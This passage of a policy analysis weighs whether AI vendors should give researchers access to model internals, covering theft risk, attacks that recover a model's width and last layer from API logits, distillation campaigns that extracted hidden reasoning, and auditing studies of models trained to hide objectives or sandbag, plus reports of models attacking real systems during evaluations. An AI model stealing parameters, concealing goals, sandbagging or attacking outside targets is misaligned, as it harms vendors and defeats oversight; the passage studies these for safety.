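| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | An intelligence agency that runs many such operations a year |
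| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The same agency when it makes the vendor a main target |

RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. The experts agreed fairly well on ordinary hacking but much less on spying, physical break-ins and other methods that states use. The levels are therefore informed judgements about what should work, and no company had tested the upper ones. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model by then, and arguably two, involving Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral.

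Vendors do not publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic gives enough detail for a rough comparison. In February 2026 it said the protections for its most capable models, which it calls ASL-3, covered attacks by criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the parameters. RAND's SL3 covers attacks by insiders, so Anthropic appears to fall somewhat short of it. In August the company said no leading developer could yet stop the most capable states, according to rud.is.

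Anthropic also expects the risk of parameter theft to grow, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and attackers are using better models. Theft also becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes other ways of using its models without safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the current version of the company's safety policy recommends RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) for the industry. SL5 is further off. Nevo called for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only in its first revision.

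Vendors can therefore claim that secrecy keeps their models from most people, but not from the most capable governments. That protection still matters, because a government that steals a model may well keep it to itself, while publication would give it to everyone.

### What one more model adds

Critics of secrecy often reply that dangerous information and capable models are already available. On this view, the relevant quantity is marginal risk:

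marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

Both terms include everything attackers can already use. A dangerous model might still have a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used this kind of comparison in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

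OpenAI tested absolute and marginal risk before it released gpt-oss. To estimate absolute risk, it trained its own harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b and measured their abilities in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. None reached what OpenAI calls High capability. To estimate marginal risk, it ran its biology tests on other companies' open-weight models. On most of these tests, at least one existing model came close to OpenAI's harmful version without any special training. The comparison was strict on gpt-oss, because attackers could have given the other models special training too. OpenAI reported no such comparison for cyberattacks.

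Marginal risk can mislead if every developer relies on it. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some test of dangerous ability, and each company considers an extra 2 points negligible. After ten such releases the best score is 70, although no company has done anything it considers risky. Developers can guard against this by also measuring absolute risk. Anthropic's August 2026 report gives both measures, which thezvi (2026) welcomes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

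People disagree about how much Mythos 5 would add to what is already public. The blogger at rud.is considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, equally capable. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for national security risks, found that open-weight models fell behind Mythos-class models in simulations of intelligence and weapons work, though they were often still capable enough to cause concern. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, but it ran tests, while the blogger only gave an opinion.

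Withholding parameters can be valuable even if open-weight models catch up within months. CMS reports fears that they could match Mythos in about six months, and describes a race to fix security flaws before then. Flaws fixed in that time will stay fixed when the open-weight models arrive. However, Anthropic finds it hard to imagine AI-assisted defences that would outweigh AI-assisted biological weapons, so a delay there may mostly postpone the danger. In both cases, the argument for secrecy weakens as a model ages, and it has little force once anyone can download something equally dangerous.

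### When the parameters stay with the host

Most of the argument from irreversibility doesn't apply when the vendor runs the service, because the vendor can cut off access quickly. Anthropic had to do so in April 2026, after contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the parameters, but Anthropic couldn't take back any answers the contractors had already received.

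Safeguards are a harder problem because a researcher who can alter activations or fine-tune a hosted model may be able to stop it from refusing harmful requests, at least in their own experiments. The vendor can still run a separate filter on the model's text output, but that filter may not recognise dangerous content in a file of activations. Vendors therefore have good reason to check who the researchers are and what they export. Anthropic already exempts some approved customers from its biology filters, while monitoring their use and checking for leaked keys. It could treat researchers the same way.

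The service would also give attackers another way in. At SL3, RAND recommends avoiding interactions that bypass monitoring and letting even authorised users reach the parameters only through software that makes copying difficult and offers "only simple forms of access". Interpretability researchers want nearly the opposite, because they need to run varied experiments on the model's internals. RAND's benchmarks allow for a public API that returns text and token probabilities and lets customers fine-tune, but they do not mention one that returns activations. A researcher whose code ran on the machines that process the parameters would nearly meet Anthropic's own definition of a sophisticated insider. A vendor could reduce this risk by offering a fixed menu of operations instead of running arbitrary code, and by limiting how much data can leave.

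Outside testing can also cause accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in a third party's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. AISI had a similar problem after giving models internet access on purpose. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, models acted against real targets, according to rud.is. Most of those actions came from Mythos 5, and in one case a model tried to slip malicious code into someone else's open-source software. None of this required the parameters to leave the vendor. But most interpretability experiments need only a prompt and a record of the computation, so a research service could run the model without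 access to the internet or other tools.

Researchers might also publish something that helps people misuse the model. Researchers can use gradients to look for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and those prompts might work on the version the vendor sells. This is probably the most direct way hosted research could make misuse easier for people outside the service. But vendors already want outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic pays people who report them, and by February 2026 it had fixed all but the most recent ones it knew of, though more slowly than it had hoped. A research service could require researchers to report a weakness privately and wait for a fix before publishing.

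Findings about how a model works are harder to contain. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues for more outside scrutiny but warns that dangerous capabilities can spread through information about a model as well as the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about techniques that improve AI systems. People can share such a technique in a short conversation, and in some cases it could make dangerous capabilities easier to build. This gives a vendor a reason to review what researchers publish about a new architecture. It is a weaker reason to stop them from studying something like how a model represents a person's name. Researchers already publish findings of that kind about open-weight models, and an attacker who wants to change a closed model's internals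 would still need the parameters.

### Whether safety is a cover for commercial motives

Because secrecy also protects revenue, critics suspect that vendors exaggerate the danger. RAND says the commercial motive has always existed and describes public safety as an additional one. A commercial motive doesn't make a safety argument wrong. It matters mainly when outsiders have to take the company's word for something, such as unpublished test results.

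A vendor that cared only about safety would restrict dangerous models even when this cost it sales and be relaxed about models it considered safe, while one that cared only about money would do roughly the reverse. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is evidence of a real concern for safety. The company tested the model's hacking abilities, published the results and, according to rud.is, held it back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. That presumably cost it sales, although a company short of computing power might have had to limit access anyway, and the publicity probably helped. Its decision not to release a stronger model, Model 2, is weaker evidence, because Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory models with no intention of releasing them.

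Anthropic's withholding of its weaker models is evidence of a commercial motive. In February the company said that models outside its ASL-3 protections "contribute little catastrophic risk", even if attackers had full access to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of these models, yet Anthropic has not published its parameters. The catastrophic risks that dominate the company's public case can't explain this decision. Anthropic might worry about lesser harms, such as fraud, but commercial reasons probably explain it. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits both safety and commercial motives, since the company judged the models safe enough to release and kept a better one to sell.

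Some measures serve both safety and commercial purposes, so it is hard to infer a company's motives from its conduct. Anthropic shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, partly to make distillation harder. It judges this defence by how much a distilled model improves at coding, hacking and biology. A rival would want the coding ability, and an attacker might want all three.

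Independent reviewers can check what a company withholds. Anthropic attributes several redactions in its February report to public safety. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on automated research and says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages missing from the public version. A reviewer with that access can judge whether a passage would help an attacker or merely embarrass the company. Vendors could let reviewers check their reasons for refusing research access in the same way. Anthropic, for example, would have to explain why outsiders shouldn't study the internals of Haiku 4.5, which it says would pose little catastrophic risk even in an attacker's hands.

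## What a model gives away through its outputs and internal values

Paying customers already learn a good deal about a closed-weight model, so the risk of showing researchers its internal values depends on how much more those values would reveal. Vendors' secrets also vary widely in size. Facts about the architecture are the smallest. A model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside its layers, fits in two bytes. Copying an ability takes much more data. A rival that wants its own model to write code as well as Claude needs gigabytes of examples of Claude writing code. The parameters of a leading model take up roughly a terabyte.

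A small amount of data can't reveal a large secret, because a file of B bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ possibilities. Someone who has received one gigabyte of results from a model can't work out a terabyte of parameters from them, unless most of that terabyte was already predictable. This limit doesn't protect small secrets, which can leak through almost any data.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

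Write h for the last token's final list of activations, d for its length (the width), v for the size of the vocabulary, and W for the grid of v × d parameters that turns the list into logits. Then

z = Wh

where z is the list of v logits. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so it has to produce 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, and the logits can't all vary freely.

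For example, suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The three logits are then h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂, so the third is the sum of the first two whatever the prompt. In a three-dimensional plot, every possible set of logits falls on one plane. Someone who saw only the logits would soon notice this and could infer that the width is 2.

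The same thing happens at full size. If w₁ to w_d are the columns of W, then

z = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

so every list of logits is a mixture of the same d columns, and all of them lie in a d-dimensional subspace. The first d lists may be independent of one another, but each later one is a combination of those before it. An observer who counts the independent lists sees the count rise with each new prompt and then stop at d. In practice rounding errors blur the count, and the observer looks for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how far the data spreads in each independent direction.

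APIs usually return probabilities, or their logarithms, for a few top tokens instead of all the logits. This protects the model less than it appears to. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the logits' restriction to d dimensions survives softmax. Customers could also recover the missing scores at the time, because the APIs let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

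The logits reveal less about W itself. Take any d × d grid G that has an inverse. Since

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

a model with the last layer WG and the activations G⁻¹h would produce exactly the same logits as the real one. An observer can therefore find W only up to an unknown d × d transformation, however many prompts they send. It might be possible to narrow this down. Vendors typically store large models with only 4 or 8 bits per parameter, and few versions of W would fit such a coarse set of values. But finding the right one is a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

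### What two teams recovered in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this first on six open-weight models, where they could check the answer, and then on five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission. For five of the six open-weight models, the width they found was within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. The model turned out to use only 757 independent directions, so the measurement was correct.

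| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. After the team corrected for the unknown transformation, the last layers it had recovered from ada and babbage matched the real ones almost exactly. The team then deleted the data.

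In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues separately collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of under $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the count up. They then guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known transformers of that width. The second guess is much weaker than the first. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the total could have been much higher.

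Finlayson and colleagues thought that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own model. That seems right, although a competitor could use the width to estimate how much the original model costs to run. OpenAI evidently wanted to protect the width, since it asked Carlini's team not to publish it.

After Carlini's team reported the problem, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The feature most vulnerable to the attack was the one that lets customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, especially in combination with reported probabilities. Carlini's team estimated that forbidding customers to use both at once would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the adjustment feature would stop the attack, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the format of answers. A vendor could also add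 noise to the outputs, or pad the last layer with dummy values so that the model looks wider than it is.

Finlayson and colleagues would rather vendors didn't fix the leak. The subspace of possible outputs differs between models and changes with almost any change to the last layer, so it can be used to identify a model. If a model's logits change while its subspace stays the same, the vendor has probably altered a hidden prompt or only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the vendor has probably retrained the whole model. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, or a company selling someone else's open-weight model as its own.

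The last layer is also a small part of a large model. With a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W has a billion parameters, about 0.2% of a model with 500 billion. The attack needs roughly one logit from the model for each parameter it recovers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below, because the steps in between are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

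Other attacks have been similarly limited. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, a theoretical paper from November 2024, lists what researchers had taken from large language models by then: the method a model uses to pick its next token, the model's prompts, and its last layer. The paper also studies when an efficient algorithm could copy a whole model from its answers, but only for much simpler models that are easier to reason about.

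Logits can also reveal information about a model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's values, to look for details of the input that the user's question had not asked about. The probes could predict many of these details better than chance from the top 20 logits, as many as ordinary APIs expose. With more of the top logits, they recovered much of the information in the model's inner layers, though generally less than probes that read the best inner layer directly. This kind of leak could matter to a vendor that puts confidential instructions in a hidden prompt, though it doesn't help anybody copy the model.

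### What activations add

Many of the steps inside a transformer have the same form as the last one. A list of activations x goes in, the model multiplies it by a grid of parameters M, and a list y comes out:

y = Mx

A customer who sees logits knows the output y of such a step but not its input x, so they can determine W only up to an unknown transformation. A researcher who reads the activations before and after the step knows both x and y, which removes that ambiguity.

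Suppose M is a d × d matrix, with d² unknown parameters. Each input list x and its output list y = Mx give d equations, one for each number in y. Pairs from d linearly independent inputs give d² equations, which determine M completely. An outsider who receives these pairs has 2d² numbers, enough to recover all d² parameters. For a width of 10,000, that is 200 million numbers to recover 100 million parameters. At two bytes each, the outsider downloads 400 megabytes to learn 200 megabytes of the model.

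Some methods recover slightly more parameters per number returned. Several grids in an attention head use the same input list, so a researcher needs only one copy of it. A researcher who can overwrite activations chooses x and needs only y in return. Gradients can reveal parameters even more directly, because the gradient of one number in y with respect to one number in x is the parameter that connects them. But each method yields at most about one parameter per number returned, so copying a model of 530 billion parameters this way would require at least roughly 530 billion numbers, or about a terabyte.

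Activations are therefore riskier than text, because they remove the obstacle that stopped Carlini and colleagues at the last layer, but they don't make the parameters easy to recover. Earlier research on small networks is consistent with this. As Carlini and colleagues recount, Milli and co-authors showed in 2019 that gradients were enough to copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit. In 2021 Zanella-Béguelin and co-authors recovered a private last layer on top of a public model. They could work out the layer's inputs, much as somebody with access to activations could.

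Carlini and colleagues also explain why the older methods fail on commercial language models, which accept only tokens as input, contain components such as attention that the methods can't handle, produce outputs with limited precision, and are far larger. A research service would remove some of these obstacles by letting researchers insert activations directly and read values before and after attention, but the models would still be as large.

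How much a service reveals about a model's parameters depends on where in the model it lets researchers read values. Between layers, each list results from many steps, some of them nonlinear, so the simple algebra above does not apply. Values read inside a layer, immediately before and after a single grid of parameters, reveal much more. Interpretability researchers often want those values too, for example when they study one attention head.

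The number of prompts is a poor measure of the risk. A single prompt of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, can supply all the pairs needed to determine a 10,000 × 10,000 grid. A fourteen-token sentence like the Mary-and-John example supplies only fourteen pairs, but a researcher who ran 100,000 such sentences and downloaded every value would have far more than enough. Most experiments of that kind need only averages. Limiting the number of prompts would therefore hardly slow a thief, but a host can make copying impractically slow by capping how much data leaves and returning averages where they are enough.

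The data can be smaller than the model in some cases, most importantly when the model differs only slightly from one that is already public. Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank update, which changes a large grid of numbers by adding the product of two thin ones. If the thin grids are 16 numbers across, the change to a 10,000 × 10,000 grid can be described with 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Someone who already had the public model would need to learn only those. A thief might also settle for a rougher copy. If 4 bits per parameter are good enough instead of 16, the minimum for the 530-billion-parameter model falls to about a quarter of a terabyte, which is still a lot to download unnoticed.

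A cap on data can't protect a model's width or number of layers, because the first complete run reveals both. A vendor could pad the lists of internal values to hide them, as Carlini and colleagues suggest for the last layer, but the padding would also hinder researchers.

Activations might also help a rival imitate the model, since the rival could train its own model to reproduce them as well as the answers. But their size makes them awkward to use for this. A token of text takes about 4 bytes, while a list of 10,000 activations takes 20,000 bytes. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take up 4 gigabytes as text, and the activations from just one layer would take up 20 terabytes. A rival with limited bandwidth would do better to collect the text, which it can already buy.

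### Copying abilities through ordinary answers

A rival can gain some of a model's abilities without any of its parameters by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Vendors distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

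OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the leading models while using less computing power. OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. According to the memo, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Chinese companies had once mainly collected models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI said they now also used the models' output to generate and clean large sets of training data and to teach their own models which answers to prefer.

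In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. The table shows the totals from both statements. The second statement is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and some of the later figures are as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

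| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges in February, and Anthropic accused it again in September together with Xiaomi and SenseTime.

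If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the February total comes to about 64 gigabytes of text and Alibaba's to about 600. The second figure approaches the size of a large model's parameters, and long passages of reasoning could push it higher. But the text is a record of what Claude wrote, and nobody has shown how to recover Claude's parameters from such a record. Buying that much text legitimately would also be affordable. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced widely available model. At that price, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million. Its operators used Opus models, which were presumably cheaper, and many accounts in such campaigns run on stolen cards and keys.

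When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

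Several of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning more than its answers. Anthropic tries to hide the full reasoning, but Alibaba's operators got Claude to write it out by adding the same instruction to every request. Another company tested over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, then scaled up the few techniques that got past Anthropic's defences. A model can be induced to repeat some of its hidden reasoning in an answer because that reasoning is text, but it can't write out its activations on request.

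### How strong the accusations are

China's government and commentators in its state press have answered more fully than the accused companies. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims by late February, according to Liu. Alibaba did not respond in June when the state-run *Global Times* asked about an earlier version of Anthropic's accusation. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common way to compress models and says the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which appeared on Anthropic's list three months later.

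The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. In September, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

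Both sides agree that distillation is common, so the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen cards. The charge of hypocrisy, which Computer Weekly also raises, is a better reply to the vendors, because the same companies are widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. That weakens their moral case but is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

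The evidence for the campaigns is fairly detailed but comes mostly from the accusers. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and information from industry partners, and that it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China and has used the campaigns to argue for this. Five companies appear on both Anthropic's list and the US agencies' list, which is some corroboration, though the agencies may have relied partly on the vendors' data.

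The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the accused companies gained. Just Security, a forum on law and policy, concludes that China's efficiency did not come from engineering alone, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures don't measure what distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, text alone gives away a commercially important part of what a model can do.

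### What paid access already exposes

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) observe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist giving deeper access because they want to protect trade secrets, although customers can already use an API to infer features of a model, extract some of its training data and distil it. The table separates what a company can already lose through an API from what it could lose only through internal access.

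| Secret | Ordinary paid access | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Recoverable where the API exposes enough about the logits | Visible at once, unless the host disguises it |
| Number and arrangement of layers | Largely hidden, apart from guesses based on the width | Visible, unless the host disguises it |
| Abilities such as coding | Open to imitation through distillation | Also open, with more information per answer but far more data to move |
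| Hidden reasoning | Partly recoverable despite safeguards | Activations might reveal more about it |
| Parameters of the last layer | At most recoverable up to an unknown transformation | Recoverable in principle, from a similar volume of data |
| Parameters of the other layers | No known method for large commercial models | Recoverable in principle, from a similar volume of data |

Refusing all access to internals therefore does little to protect a model's abilities, because others can copy them from its text outputs using accounts that almost anyone can open. Protecting the architecture is a better reason to hesitate, because a limit on downloads can't keep it secret. The parameters are the most valuable secret, but they are also the easiest to defend on a hosted service, because a thief would need an enormous amount of data and the host controls how much goes out.

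Restricting who can use a model also seems to help prevent distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are open only to selected organisations. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, found its defences harder to get past and switched to an Opus model. But restricting access depends on good identity checks. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A service for interpretability researchers would attract the same people, who could use a false university affiliation to get activations as well as text.

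## What outsiders can and cannot learn without the internals

The public would lose very little from vendors' refusal to share internals if researchers could learn as much from a model's text as from its activations. Testing this requires comparing audits that differ only in access, and few experiments do so cleanly. The results so far suggest that outsiders can measure some things, such as bias, well from outputs alone, but do much worse when a developer or a model produces outputs that conceal what they are looking for.

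### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in January 2024, companies had given outside auditors little more than black-box access to their leading models. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits could mislead people as well as miss problems.

A language model accepts far more possible prompts than anyone could try, so an auditor can test only a few, and the choice of prompts biases the result. A bad answer proves that a fault exists, but good answers can't rule one out. A developer who knows roughly what the auditor will ask can train the model to do well on those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them.

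An auditor with access to a model's internals can run more kinds of tests. A search guided by gradients often finds prompts that make the model fail but look like gibberish, which nobody would have thought to try. The auditor can also disturb the activations directly, which is a harder test of whether the model behaves well. Fine-tuning on a few examples can show whether an ability that the developer trained away comes back.

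Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With only text, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering, but with access to activations, the auditor can also train a classifier on them to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This test is hard to apply in practice because a capable model almost certainly keeps track of what its user has said. The classifier will therefore usually succeed, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the information to pander. If the classifier fails, it may just have been too simple to detect the information.

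Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. But their paper mostly surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much each one improves an audit. One of its examples also supports the vendors' position. People developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from an open-weight model, then tried them on the closed models. Outsiders could therefore get some of the benefit of gradients without access to the internals of the vendor's model.

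### The auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known test of how much access matters. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how a group including Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger gave a version of Claude a hidden objective. They invented about 52 biases that a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, might have. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They trained Claude to exploit these biases and then to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it.

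| | Samples of the training data | No training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the parameters | Three teams, all succeeded | No team |
| API only | No team | One team, failed |

Two cells of the table are empty, so the game can't show which kind of access made the difference. The successful teams could inspect the model's internals and also read some of its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success "relied heavily" on the training data. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was always going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API.

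The interpretability work also depended on the training data. Some of it used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a large set, which researchers then try to label. With it, they found features that were active when the model pursued its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) indicate in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the original autoencoder had learned from the documents that planted the objective. An outsider with activations but no training data could not have built the same tool.

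One technique required no access to the model's internals. The model had learned to keep its secret when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". The model revealed the secret in 1.2% of these samples, and in 11.4% when the researchers had it continue a third-person text about the assistant.

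Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game repeatedly without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data won 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic concluded that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. This is better evidence that access to internals itself helps, although Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

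Shared interpretability access would give researchers activations but not training data, which vendors guard at least as closely. No team in the auditing game had activations without training data, so its results are weaker evidence about such access than people sometimes assume.

### Cases where internals helped little

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, and the best black-box tools beat every tool that used internals. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. In each investigation it could also chat with the model, and it then made ten guesses about its hidden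 behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with the easiest models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted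 time on them.

Results varied a great deal by behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Among the easiest models, the agent found this once in 16 runs with chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 times with the best black-box tools. Other models gave only praise to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that used internals helped the agent find this, but it did so in nearly every run with a tool that made the model write the user's messages.

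These results count strongly against the claim that internals improve every audit. They are weaker evidence about what human researchers could do, because they also depend on how the agent used its tools. When the agent had a simple tool for continuing plain text, it did not use the tool in two thirds of runs. Three of the five tools that used internals reported on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, whereas a researcher could choose new prompts to follow up a suspicion. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours leave clearer traces in a model than natural ones do, which would make interpretability look better than it is.

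The best-performing tools also need permissions that a chat product doesn't give. An auditor must be able to write the beginning of the model's reply or bypass the chat format altogether. A vendor could allow this without revealing any activations, so it would be a small concession for a company that worries about exposing its architecture.

Fine-tuning was the most useful kind of access in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those. Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Comparing outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Classifiers trained on activations did better, but they also reacted to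 harmless quirks the first team had planted, and the second team wasn't sure when to trust them.

Once the investigators could fine-tune the models, they got two out of five right, which is still a poor score. But fine-tuning on a single worked example of the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so it was better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that the model had been sandbagging. A vendor could offer this kind of fine-tuning without giving outsiders access to activations.

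### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

The auditing game changed two kinds of access at once. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power separately on three tasks.

For each task, researchers trained a probe to predict what an auditor wants to know from what the auditor can see. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, starting with the output, then adding the scores or probabilities behind it, and then adding one hidden layer at a time, counting back from the output. They also varied the number of queries and the number of parameters in the probe, and ran every combination 64 times with different random choices. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can use more queries to make up for having less access.

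They measured two of the tasks by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
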